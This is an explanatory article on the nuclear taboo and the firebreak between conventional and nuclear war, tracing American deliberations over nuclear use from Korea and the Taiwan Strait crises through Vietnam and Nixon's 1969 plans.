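# The nuclear taboo and the firebreak between conventional and nuclear war

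## What are the nuclear taboo and the firebreak?

The nuclear taboo is the shared belief that using nuclear weapons first in a war is wrong. In military strategy, the firebreak is a conceptual barrier between conventional and nuclear war, meant to stop the first from escalating into the second. Writers on both start from the fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped atomic bombs on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima, on 6 August 1945, and Nagasaki, three days later. Nuclear-armed states have fought many wars since then and lost some. "Use" has a narrow sense in this literature. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, applies the word to dropping or launching a weapon for any purpose except a test. Governments have tested nuclear weapons, made threats with them and built alliances on them throughout this period, but none of this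 counts as use.

### The weapons and who has them

The yield of a bomb is the energy of its explosion, expressed as the weight of TNT, a chemical explosive, that would release the same amount. A very heavy conventional bomb yields about one ton. A kiloton is a thousand tons, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. Hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing light atoms, can yield megatons, or millions of tons. The first American hydrogen device, tested in November 1952, yielded 10.4 megatons, more than 500 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, according to Watts (2013), in *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded only about 500 tons and was probably a partial failure.

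A conventional bomb does damage through blast and flying fragments. A nuclear explosion also produces blast, along with heat strong enough to burn people and start fires at a distance. In its first moments it gives off a burst of neutrons and gamma rays, known as prompt radiation. Fallout, the radioactive material that settles out of the air afterwards, can travel long distances. By July 1953, strontium-90, a radioactive product of weapons tests, had turned up in animal bones and milk products.

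The harm a nuclear strike does depends heavily on the target. In *Preparing for Adversary Employment of Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*, the American officer James Gifford (2025) modelled a 10-kiloton strike on a brigade of motorised infantry spread out in the field. In the model, the brigade lost two of its fifteen combat companies and kept about 85 percent of its strength. More than 200 soldiers became severe casualties, most of them from radiation, which would not kill them at first but would require treatment beyond what a company medic can give. Gifford wants commanders not to assume that one such bomb ends a campaign, because a government that overestimates the damage may overreact. The model is fair for this case, but dispersed troops, some of them in armoured vehicles, are a hard target. The Hiroshima bomb was about 50 percent more powerful and fell on a city, where it immediately killed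 an estimated 70,000 to 80,000 people.

A tactical nuclear weapon is one for battlefield or regional use, defined by its delivery system and mission rather than its yield, though news reports often treat "tactical" and "low-yield" as synonyms. Gifford explains that in American practice, strategic weapons are those delivered by missile submarine, intercontinental missile or heavy bomber, the systems that arms control treaties have limited. Artillery shells, landmines and short-range missiles fall outside that class whatever their yield. A nuclear shell that the US Army fired from a cannon in Nevada in May 1953 had a yield of 15 kilotons, as much as the Hiroshima bomb, while a missile submarine can carry a smaller warhead than that. "Low-yield" refers only to energy and usually means 10 kilotons or less. Nobody has fixed a limit, however, and Gifford finds that people often put it at 100 kilotons,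 which would make the Hiroshima bomb a low-yield weapon.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. The stockpile estimate was roughly 130 higher than a year earlier.

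### Deterrence, first use and the threshold

The usual explanation for why nuclear weapons stay unused is deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the action would do him good. The forces behind the threat have to survive the attack they are meant to prevent, a point that RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a late-1950s essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, emphasized. Bombers that an enemy can destroy on the ground do not deter him, however many there are, so deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack.

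First use means being the first side in a conflict to use a nuclear weapon. The nuclear threshold is the point at which a state would use one. A state that would do so only if its existence were at stake has a high threshold. NATO had a low one in December 1954, when it authorised its commanders to plan on using nuclear weapons promptly against a Soviet attack, even if the Soviets had not used them first.

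### A belief about first use

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. She distinguishes this prohibition, which is a belief about right and wrong, from states' record of non-use. Eighty years of non-use therefore do not by themselves show that a taboo exists, since leaders might have held back for other reasons. Tannenwald looks for evidence of the taboo in opinion polls, diplomatic statements, UN resolutions, treaties, military planning and officials' private scruples.

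Anthropologists use the word "taboo" for things that people do not do, say or touch because danger attaches to them. Tannenwald finds much of this in the nuclear case: a prohibition, danger, and an expectation that a breach would have terrible or unpredictable consequences. She also describes a "bright line" between non-use and use. A driver can exceed a speed limit by a little, but any use of a nuclear weapon crosses this line completely and changes the world for everyone.

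Other features of the nuclear case don't fit the idea of a taboo well. Hindus who observe the taboo on beef avoid beef itself, whereas nuclear-armed states own nuclear weapons, maintain them and openly rehearse their use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five of these states to keep their weapons pending disarmament. There was also no general legal ban when Tannenwald wrote. The International Court of Justice had advised in 1996 that nuclear use would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not reach a definite answer for a state whose survival was at stake. In 2017 a majority of the world's states adopted a treaty that bans both use and possession, but it binds only the states that join it, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

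For Tannenwald, the decisive evidence of a taboo is that the people concerned talked about one. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told the National Security Council in October 1953 that the government must somehow "remove the taboo" from nuclear weapons. Only eight years had passed since Nagasaki, hardly long enough for a tradition to form, and Dulles disliked the taboo he was describing. Tannenwald argues that such a belief constrains even leaders who do not share it, when they think others do.

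### Norm, taboo, tradition, convention

These words often stand in for each other, and much of the dispute about non-use depends on keeping them apart.

A norm is a shared standard of right and wrong conduct, such as the rule that armies should not aim at civilians. That rule survived the Second World War as a standard, even though a single American fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people. People argue over norms, weigh them against other aims and make exceptions. A taboo is a norm so strong that people ordinarily don't weigh it against other aims at all, as when a devout Hindu declines beef without comparing it with lamb.

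A tradition is a record of conduct and the expectations it has created, whether or not moral conviction supports them. President Lyndon Johnson appealed to one in September 1964, when he said that for "19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another". In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) was struck that Johnson had counted the years. He took Johnson to be treating the record as an investment that any new use of nuclear weapons would throw away.

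A convention is a rule that each party keeps because it expects the others to keep it. In Schelling's example from the Korean War, the United States did not bomb airfields in China, on the understanding that Chinese air attacks started from North Korea. Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, although nobody thought flying straight from Manchuria was immoral. Schelling sees the special status of nuclear weapons similarly, and he points out that "conventional" weapons are conventional in two senses, because they are ordinary and because a tacit agreement permits their use.

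The differences would matter most after a breach. When one side breaks a convention, the other usually feels free to follow. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who prefers to call nuclear non-use a tradition, holds that a single violation easily disrupts a tradition, while a taboo is more robust. Tannenwald accepts this test and thinks the nuclear taboo might pass it. If terrorists used a nuclear bomb, for example, states could treat it as an outrage and feel a stronger revulsion at nuclear use than before. But she concedes that the nuclear taboo differs from the taboo on incest, which survives any number of violations, most of them hidden, in a large society that goes on condemning them. A nuclear explosion in war would be public, and the society of states is small and has few means of containing the damage, so even a limited use might set a precedent. Since no such breach has occurred,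 the case for "taboo" over "tradition" rests for now on what people say and how they plan.

### The firebreak

A firebreak is a strip of woodland that foresters clear to stop a fire from spreading. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, traced the word's use for the divide between conventional and nuclear war to Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst in the Pentagon. He singled out a speech that Enthoven gave in Los Angeles on 10 February 1963. Brodie himself had already expressed the idea in 1959, when he wrote of a "vast watershed of difference" between using nuclear weapons and not using them.

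By the time Brodie (1965) wrote *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, "firebreak" referred to both an observation and a policy. The observation was that nuclear weapons differ in kind from all others, which Brodie thought almost everyone now had to accept. The policy was to make that difference the main barrier against escalation, the growth of a war to higher levels of violence, and to build enough conventional forces to fight without nuclear weapons. Brodie disputed the policy, partly because it could work only if the Soviet Union believed in the barrier too.

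His objection shows one way the firebreak differs from the taboo. A government that thinks first use is wrong has a reason to refrain whatever its enemy believes, but a firebreak does little to keep a war conventional unless both sides observe it.

The motive can differ as well, because a state could respect the firebreak from fear alone. Enthoven's own reasoning is a good example. Six days before the Los Angeles speech, he explained his views to a group of military planners, whose notes are in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). He told them that when both sides have comparable tactical nuclear weapons, starting to use them is in most situations not to America's advantage, because any region where it happens becomes "an area of mutual disaster". He thought the United States was better off without them at sea too, given the high risk of escalation. The notes contain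 no suggestion that nuclear use would be immoral.

Someone can also hold the moral belief without trusting the barrier, and expect any war between nuclear powers to go nuclear eventually. Brodie saw that these were separate matters. He wrote that there might be good reasons to avoid nuclear weapons altogether, and that using them might also set off uncontrolled escalation, but that evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

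Later writers have not always kept the terms apart. Watts treats a wide firebreak, a high nuclear threshold and a strong taboo as equivalent ways of saying that a country's leaders are very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This works as a rough description, but it doesn't distinguish between reasons for reluctance, and a threshold can be high without a taboo. Watts himself judged in 2013 that North Korea's threshold might well be high, because using a nuclear weapon against the United States or South Korea would almost certainly bring the regime's prompt destruction.

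### What people expected

In the 1950s many senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". Dulles spoke in 1957 of the "ultimate inevitability" that tactical nuclear weapons would gain conventional status. A year later Lieutenant General James Gavin gave practical reasons for this: cost, effectiveness against enemy weapons and ease of handling.

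These forecasts were partly wishes, since Gavin had promoted tactical nuclear weapons within the army and Dulles was campaigning to remove the stigma attached to them. But people who dreaded the weapons also expected them to be used. The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow declared in December 1960 that within ten years at most some of the bombs would go off, and he called this "the certainty". Schelling later remembered Snow as forecasting a "mathematical certainty" of thermonuclear war, but Snow had claimed less than that, since a bomb can also go off by accident. Schelling also recalled that nobody seemed to find Snow's forecast extravagant.

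History supported their prediction. Weapons that prove useful in one war are usually used in the next, and armies have generally come to accept new ones as legitimate. Military preparations also suggested that nuclear weapons would be used. Sweden and Switzerland once assumed that they would acquire them as they would any other new equipment, and the world's arsenals kept growing, to nearly 70,000 weapons in the 1980s. The ten years in Snow's prediction ended in 1970. By then American ground troops had been fighting in Vietnam for more than five years, and the United States had not used a nuclear weapon, even though its enemy had none to retaliate with.

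## Why did the United States not use nuclear weapons in the crises of the 1950s?

American officials considered nuclear strikes in four Asian crises during the 1950s: the Korean War, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and two confrontations with China over small islands in the Taiwan Strait. None of the opposing armies had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, which supported all of them, had tested its first device in August 1949, but in June 1950 it could reach the United States only with one-way bomber flights or by smuggling weapons into harbours on merchant ships. The United States then had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to carry them to Soviet targets, according to *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman 1988). Fear of nuclear retaliation was therefore much weaker than it later became, which makes other reasons for holding back easier to see.

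### Korea under Truman

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. That evening President Harry Truman asked the air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could if they used atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the war, and nobody in the room objected.

Proposals to use the bomb in Korea itself came mostly from generals. In July Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, told Vandenberg he saw "a unique use for the atomic bomb" in cutting off Chinese troops if they entered North Korea. At the end of the month Truman sent ten B-29 bombers across the Pacific to Guam, carrying atomic bombs without their fissile cores. One crashed on take-off in California, killing the officer who was to command the strike force. The *New York Times* reported the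 movement, and Dingman suspects that the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, leaked it to get Beijing's attention. China still began preparing to intervene in August.

Chinese troops attacked in strength in late November. At a press conference on the 30th, Truman promised "whatever steps are necessary", and a reporter asked whether they included the atomic bomb (Truman Library transcript, 1950). Truman replied that they included every weapon. He added that there had "always been active consideration" of the bomb and that the commander in the field would have charge of it. He also called it a terrible weapon that should not be used on "innocent men, women, and children". The White House explained later that day that only the president could authorise its use and that he had not done so.

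Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington. A wartime agreement of 1943 had required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb, but they had ended that arrangement in 1948. Truman now told Attlee privately that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down made it no better, according to the note taken by Jessup, an American diplomat. The University of Toronto Libraries' *Truman-Attlee Discussions* relates that Acheson then told Attlee the communiqué should contain no commitment to consult. In the published version, Truman said only that he hoped never to need the bomb and intended to keep Attlee informed, the New Zealand Press Association's *Meeting Communist Threat* reported.

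Attlee did not stop a nuclear strike, because the United States was not about to launch one. On the day he arrived, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recommended telling him that the United States had "no intention" of using the bomb in Korea, except to protect an evacuation or prevent a "major military disaster". Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers, opposed using the bomb there. State Department officials had already concluded in November that the damage to UN unity and to America's standing in Asia, along with the risk of war with China, outweighed any military gain. Tannenwald quotes one of them, who wrote that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". General Lawton Collins, the army chief, went to Tokyo, found MacArthur guardedly optimistic about the front, and announced that he saw no need for atomic bombs.

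Truman took his most serious step the following spring. On 6 April 1951 he called in Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) sets out how a 1946 law gave this civilian body ownership of all fissile material. Truman told Dean that enemy aircraft were parked wingtip to wingtip in Manchuria and that Soviet submarines were massed at Vladivostok. Dean agreed to transfer nine complete bombs to the air force, which sent them to Guam. They were the first to leave the country since 1945. General Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, received qualified authority to launch atomic strikes if a major air attack came from outside Korea. No such attack came, and the bombs returned home in late June.

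Dingman finds that Truman's picture was much more alarming than that week's intelligence reports. He also sees a domestic motive. Truman was about to dismiss MacArthur and needed the Joint Chiefs' support. Sending the bombs could show them that he objected to MacArthur's public statements, not to the strategy behind them. Dingman infers this motive from the sequence of events, which were close together. The chiefs agreed to the dismissal two days after the meeting with Dean.

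### Korea under Eisenhower

Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 wanting to end the stalemated Korean War. The minutes of his National Security Council show that he was more interested in atomic weapons than his generals were. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that on 11 February he suggested using tactical atomic weapons on Kaesong, an area of about 28 square miles that had been neutral ground for truce talks but was now, according to the field commander, full of enemy troops. Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unwise even to mention the idea to allies yet. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that the Soviets had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and he wanted to "break down this false distinction".

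The *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting* (1953) records that on 31 March Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Eisenhower admitted that Korea offered few good tactical targets, but he thought the bombs worth using if they brought a substantial victory and moved the front north to the narrow waist of the peninsula. Dulles conceded that the United States could not use one in the present state of world opinion. When a civilian consultant urged dropping a couple anyway, Eisenhower said that perhaps they should, but that the allies expected to be the battleground in any atomic war with the Soviet Union.

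Eisenhower kept looking for targets for atomic weapons. On 6 May he proposed testing a bomb on one of four North Korean airfields that the enemy was trying to reopen, and said he had come to regard it as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". According to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 143d Meeting* (1953), Bradley doubted that the airfields were worthwhile targets. A week later Eisenhower asked about using a bomb that penetrates the ground before exploding against Chinese dugouts, and suggested that atomic weapons might be cheaper "dollar-wise" than shipping conventional ammunition to the front. According to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting* (1953), General John Hull answered that tests in Nevada had produced an effect like an earthquake, but perhaps too little destruction to justify the weapon. The chiefs did want considerable numbers of atomic bombs for any operation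 outside Korea.

On 20 May they presented a plan for that wider war, including the complete destruction of the Communist air force. Tannenwald reports that Collins proposed using mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts so that atomic weapons could hit them in the open. According to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting* (1953), Eisenhower's "one great anxiety" was that the Soviet air force would bomb the almost defenceless cities of Japan. A week earlier, the acting secretary of state, Walter Bedell Smith, had warned him that NATO would probably break up for a time, and Eisenhower had replied that the country desperately needed its allies. The council adopted the plan as a "general guide" in case the truce talks failed. The plan needed about a year of preparation, and Eisenhower did not order the preparation to begin.

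Tannenwald and Dingman disagree about how close this came to nuclear use. Tannenwald thinks use was a real prospect, avoided partly because China settled when it did and partly because the emerging taboo prevented "a casual resort to nuclear weapons" in the meantime. Dingman thinks the council never came near a decision. The services disagreed about how to use the bomb, Collins attached so many conditions that they nearly ruled out tactical use, and Bradley said in April that the best course was "to drag our feet". Dingman seems right about the state of the plan. But Eisenhower was talking in secret to his own advisers, so his enthusiasm wasn't a bluff aimed at China.

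### Did a nuclear threat end the Korean War?

In January 1956 Dulles told *Life* magazine that he had conveyed an "unmistakable warning" of nuclear attack to Beijing, and that its success was "a pretty fair inference". He had supposedly sent the warning through Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, whom he met in New Delhi on 21 and 22 May 1953. Dingman consulted the American record of those conversations. According to that record, Dulles said that if the truce talks collapsed, Washington would probably make "a stronger rather than a lesser military exertion", which might extend the area of conflict. When Nehru raised the danger again the next day, Dulles made no comment and let the subject drop. He did not mention nuclear weapons in either response.

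The dates also weaken Dulles's account. Stalin died on 5 March, and Soviet documents available since the 1990s show that his successors decided on 19 March to end the war. On 30 March China accepted, with qualifications, that prisoners of war need not go home against their will. Disagreement over this had been the main obstacle to a truce. Dulles did not meet Nehru until seven weeks later. Eisenhower also made no visible nuclear move. He approved an overseas deployment on 20 June, mainly for longer-term reasons, but at the armistice on 27 July no American nuclear weapon was close enough to be used in the fighting. Sherman Adams, his White House chief of staff, wrote in a memoir eight years later that atomic missiles had gone to Okinawa that spring, but the deployment records contradict him.

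A weaker version of the claim, that general fear of a wider war hurried the final weeks of bargaining, may still be true. Chinese leaders knew that the United States had the bomb and that its new president wanted to end the war, and the last bargaining over prisoners took place after the New Delhi talks. But in spring 1951, China launched its largest ground offensive of the war up to then while the United States had nine complete bombs assigned to the Pacific. It is unclear whether Chinese leaders knew about those bombs.

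### A policy of treating them as ordinary

On 30 October 1953, three months after the Korean armistice, Eisenhower approved a new national security policy, NSC 162/2. Under this policy, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" if hostilities broke out. Eisenhower wanted to spend less on defence, and nuclear weapons looked cheaper than large armies.

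Taken alone, the sentence removes the distinction that Dulles called false. But officials soon disagreed about what it permitted, and they settled on a narrow reading in which the services could plan on having nuclear weapons but the president would still decide in each case whether to use them. The main allies did not accept even the general idea. According to minutes published by the Office of the Historian, Dulles reported after a December conference with the British and French in Bermuda that there was "very stubborn resistance" to any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the Communists restarted the Korean War.

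### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

In March 1954 the Viet Minh, the Communist-led army fighting French rule in Vietnam, besieged a large French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, a valley in the north-west. Admiral Radford, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the French chief of staff, Paul Ély, discussed a night raid on the besiegers by American B-29s from the Philippines. As they discussed it, the plan, called Operation Vulture, would have used conventional bombs.

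Douglas MacArthur II, a State Department official and the general's nephew, described the nuclear version in a memorandum to Dulles on 7 April. A Pentagon study group had concluded that three tactical atomic weapons, properly used, would be enough to smash the Viet Minh effort there, and Radford wanted to know whether Washington could raise this with the French. MacArthur objected that the approach would certainly leak and cause an outcry in parliaments across the free world. There is no sign that Dulles pursued the idea.

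But Georges Bidault, the French foreign minister, later said that Dulles had taken him aside in Paris that April and offered him two atomic bombs, which he declined because they would have killed the garrison along with its attackers. When the story reached Dulles in August 1954, he denied it. American law did not allow such a gift, and Dulles thought Bidault might have misunderstood his statement to NATO ministers on 23 April that they must treat nuclear weapons as "having become conventional". The two men spoke through interpreters or in each other's languages, and French colleagues described Bidault as exhausted. Bidault probably misunderstood, but the White House did discuss such a gift. A note of 30 April by Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, records that the president and Vice-President Richard Nixon doubted that the bomb would be effective around Dien Bien Phu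 but were willing to consider letting the French have a few "new weapons".

That note is hard to reconcile with the best-known quotation from the episode. The historian Stephen Ambrose reported that Eisenhower told him years later how he had rebuked Cutler: "You boys must be crazy." Eisenhower supposedly added that the United States could not use those awful things against Asians for the second time in less than ten years. He may have said it, but nothing written in 1954 confirms the remark, and his appointment records show that Ambrose greatly exaggerated the time they spent together.

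Washington ruled out the conventional raid before it had to decide on the atomic one, because of a dispute over whether to intervene at all. Ridgway, now army chief, opposed intervention, and of the other chiefs only Nathan Twining of the air force gave Radford even qualified support. Congressional leaders would not agree without allies, above all Britain, and the British cabinet refused in late April. The garrison fell on 7 May.

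### The Taiwan Strait, 1954–55

After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists kept Taiwan and several islands close to the mainland, including Quemoy and Matsu. China began shelling Quemoy heavily in September 1954. Most of the Joint Chiefs wanted to defend the islands, attacking the mainland if necessary, but Ridgway again dissented.

Dulles returned from a tour of Asia in March 1955 convinced that the islands could not be held without atomic weapons, because only they could disable the mainland airfields. He told the National Security Council this on March 10 and said that the public needed to be prepared. On March 16, a reporter asked Eisenhower about using tactical atomic weapons in a general war in Asia. Eisenhower answered that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

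Eisenhower had been more cautious in private five days earlier. Meeting a few advisers on 11 March, he worried about the effect in Europe of using atomic weapons for the sake of Quemoy and Matsu. He thought the United States should first help the Nationalists to defend themselves. If it had to intervene, it should begin with conventional weapons and use atomic weapons only at the end, after telling its allies. His public description of the bomb as ordinary ammunition was presumably meant in part for Beijing, although he had said much the same to his own advisers in 1953.

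China never attempted a landing on either island. On 23 April its premier, Zhou Enlai, offered talks with the United States, and the shelling stopped soon afterwards. In the *Life* interview, Dulles counted this as another success for threats. The order of events fits his claim better here than in Korea, because explicit nuclear statements came before Zhou's offer. But it does not show that China had been planning to invade Quemoy.

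### The Taiwan Strait, 1958

China resumed the bombardment on 23 August 1958 and tried to cut off Quemoy's supplies. American planning for this crisis is unusually well documented because Morton Halperin wrote an official history of it at RAND in 1966. The government released a censored version in 1975. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst who had copied the whole study in the early 1970s, brought the censored pages to wide public attention through the *New York Times* in May 2021.

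In those pages Twining, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained that American aircraft would begin by dropping small nuclear bombs on Chinese airfields near the coast. If China did not then break off its attack, he saw no alternative to nuclear strikes deep into the country, as far north as Shanghai. He thought this would almost certainly bring nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and possibly against Okinawa, where the United States had large bases. He argued that if national policy was to defend the islands, the United States had to accept the consequences. General Laurence Kuter, who commanded the air force in the Pacific, wanted to use nuclear weapons from the start. He saw merit in confining the first strikes to air bases if that would forestall "some misguided humanitarian's intention" to fight with conventional bombs.

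Eisenhower insisted on conventional bombs and kept the nuclear decision for himself. In late August the Joint Chiefs told the Pacific command to expect authority for only conventional weapons at first, but to prepare for atomic ones. The order was awkward for forces that had spent five years organising around NSC 162/2. But according to Halperin, officials agreed that nuclear strikes would have to follow quickly if conventional defence failed, because they did not want another Korea.

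Conventional forces kept Quemoy supplied. American warships escorted convoys to within three miles of the island, Nationalist crews got better at landing cargo under fire, and Nationalist pilots with new American air-to-air missiles won most of their battles. In September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, warned that a nuclear attack on China would meet a nuclear reply, but supplies were getting through by the time he said so this plainly. China suspended the shelling on 6 October.

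### How much weight each reason will bear

No president turned down an urgent request to use nuclear weapons in any of these crises. The events that might have forced the choice, such as a massed air attack from Manchuria, the collapse of the truce talks or a landing on Quemoy, did not happen. The records therefore give reasons why presidents set the conditions for use so high, but they cannot show what Truman or Eisenhower would have done if those conditions had been met.

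A shortage of bombs was a reason for restraint only at the start of the decade. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs did not want to use up a small stockpile in Asia when they might need it in Europe, but by 1953 the United States had 1,187 bombs, according to Tannenwald.

In the Korean papers, the most common military objection to using the bomb is a lack of good targets. The difficulty was partly real, since practice missions in autumn 1951 showed how hard it was to find large bodies of enemy troops in time to bomb them. But Tannenwald noticed that officers who wanted to use the bomb generally saw good targets in Korea, while those who opposed it saw none. A research team working with MacArthur's command reported many good targets in March 1951. So officers may have raised the objection partly because they were reluctant to use the bomb for other reasons. The objection also hardly applies to the Taiwan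 Strait, where the airfields were fixed and easy to find.

Fear that the Soviet Union would enter the war mattered whenever the plan was to attack China. The minutes quote Eisenhower's worry about Japanese cities, and Twining expected retaliation in 1958. This fear explains less about why the United States did not use nuclear weapons within Korea or Vietnam alone, since Truman's advisers generally judged that Moscow would not yet risk a world war.

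The best-supported explanation is that allied and Asian opinion restrained the United States. It was cited at the time in all four crises, often by officials who regretted the constraint. Dulles was trying to remove it, so he had no motive to invent it. In December 1950 American diplomats at the United Nations were already reporting the charge that their country was "willing to use mass destruction methods on Asians but not on Europeans". The opposition was both prudential and moral, because Europeans feared becoming the battlefield and many people also thought the weapon monstrous.

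There is little contemporary evidence of the presidents' own moral reluctance. Truman made his remark about innocent women and children during the crisis itself. Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department under Truman, called nuclear weapons "offensive to all morality" in a private letter of July 1954. Most of the other testimony came much later. Ridgway, who had held conditional authority for atomic strikes in 1951, wrote in a 1967 book that using the bomb for anything short of retaliation or national survival was "the ultimate in immorality". Truman recalled after leaving office that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Dean Rusk, Acheson's assistant secretary for the Far East, said in an interview published in 1989 that all-out war on China would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain", and that Truman "never spent an instant even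 thinking about it". Truman may well have ruled out destroying Chinese cities, but he also sent nine atomic bombs to Guam.

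## Why have nuclear-armed states accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons?

The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, both to opponents without nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Argentina seized British islands, and Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia. None of the nuclear-armed governments used nuclear weapons in response.

A government shows restraint only when it gives up something that would have helped it. Writers on the taboo often cite these wars as evidence of restraint, but a nuclear weapon is little help against an army that nobody can find. It might still frighten an enemy into giving in, as American leaders hoped it would in Japan. Whether each war is evidence of restraint therefore depends on what the government stood to lose, what a bomb could have achieved and whether another nuclear power was likely to retaliate.

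### Vietnam: the search for targets

The United States fought in Vietnam to preserve a non-Communist state in the South and to show that it stood by its allies. About 58,000 Americans died, but the war never threatened American territory.

The most detailed study of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam grew out of a Pentagon official's remark, overheard in spring 1966, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. The physicist Freeman Dyson later recalled the official saying that it might be a good idea to throw in a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the other side guessing. Dyson and three other members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, set out to calculate what would happen. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) considered only strikes on military targets in the combat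 zone and deliberately avoided moral judgments.

They found that troops made poor targets. In army war games a nuclear strike caused about 100 enemy casualties on average, but the games committed large forces to intense battles within a few days, whereas the real enemy moved in small groups under forest cover. In one army exercise, the crew of a two-seat reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over targets such as an infantry company and an artillery battery, and found none of them.

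Blowing down forest across the supply trails looked more promising. Several hundred large weapons could block the mountain routes, but Dyson and colleagues guessed that 50,000 men could reopen a substantial part of them in a month or two. More strikes would then do little, because "a tree can only be blown down once". Replacing the conventional bombing campaign against North Vietnam would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year, roughly a tenth of the American arsenal at the time.

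The possibility of nuclear retaliation further weakened the case for using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. American forces there were concentrated at 14 bases, and about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each, fired from just outside the bases, would have essentially destroyed their ability to fight. The Soviet Union or China would have had to supply the weapons, and carrying them south on foot could have taken months. A few scattered attacks were therefore more likely than a coordinated one, but even those would have caused extremely high casualties. The study's political section, excerpted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, predicts that the political effects of American first use would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic". Japan, for example, might abandon its treaty obligations.

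If the overheard remark alarmed the four scientists, they probably hoped for a negative answer, and a military argument was the kind most likely to persuade the Pentagon. They also called almost all their conclusions tentative. They did judge airfields ideal targets, and thought nuclear strikes would quickly close the ten that North Vietnam still had in service. The study supports the claim that nuclear weapons could have done serious damage in Vietnam, but not enough to end the war.

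Khe Sanh, an American base near the North Vietnamese border, was a harder case because the enemy offered a concentrated target. In early 1968 a large North Vietnamese force surrounded the base, much as the Viet Minh had surrounded Dien Bien Phu. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, began secret planning for nuclear use under the name Fracture Jaw. According to the defence website 19FortyFive, President Johnson cancelled the planning when he discovered it. Conventional bombing then helped the garrison hold out.

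### Nixon's plans, 1969–72

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 believing that nuclear threats worked. He had been Eisenhower's vice-president and, according to the historians Burr and Kimball (2015), had accepted the doubtful story that a nuclear warning ended the Korean War. In July 1969 Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, began warning North Vietnam of "measures of great consequence and force" if the peace talks made no progress by 1 November.

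The measures were a plan called Duck Hook, mainly for mining North Vietnam's ports and bombing its cities and industry. A planning paper of 13 September also included options for the "clean nuclear interdiction" of three passes between North Vietnam and Laos and for a nuclear attack on two railway lines to China. Burr and Kimball think "clean" meant a weapon that would produce little fallout, perhaps a low-yield one exploded in the air. The JASON scientists had thought a nuclear bomb could close passes like these, but only for a while.

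It is uncertain how seriously anyone took these options. In *Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam*, Burr and Kimball (2006) published a memorandum of 29 September in which Kissinger's aides Anthony Lake and Roger Morris said Nixon should decide beforehand how far he would go, since he could not "confront the issue of using tactical nuclear weapons in the midst of the exercise". Lake later said he had no memory of any nuclear planning. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, said he had thought the idea laughable and had told Kissinger to "just forget it".

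Nixon cancelled Duck Hook in the first week of October. Laird and Secretary of State William Rogers opposed it, and Nixon doubted that the public would support an operation lasting three to six months. Large antiwar demonstrations were due in October and November. His threats had also failed to change Hanoi's position. These reasons applied to the whole operation, which was mostly conventional, so the cancellation is weak evidence of a specific reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

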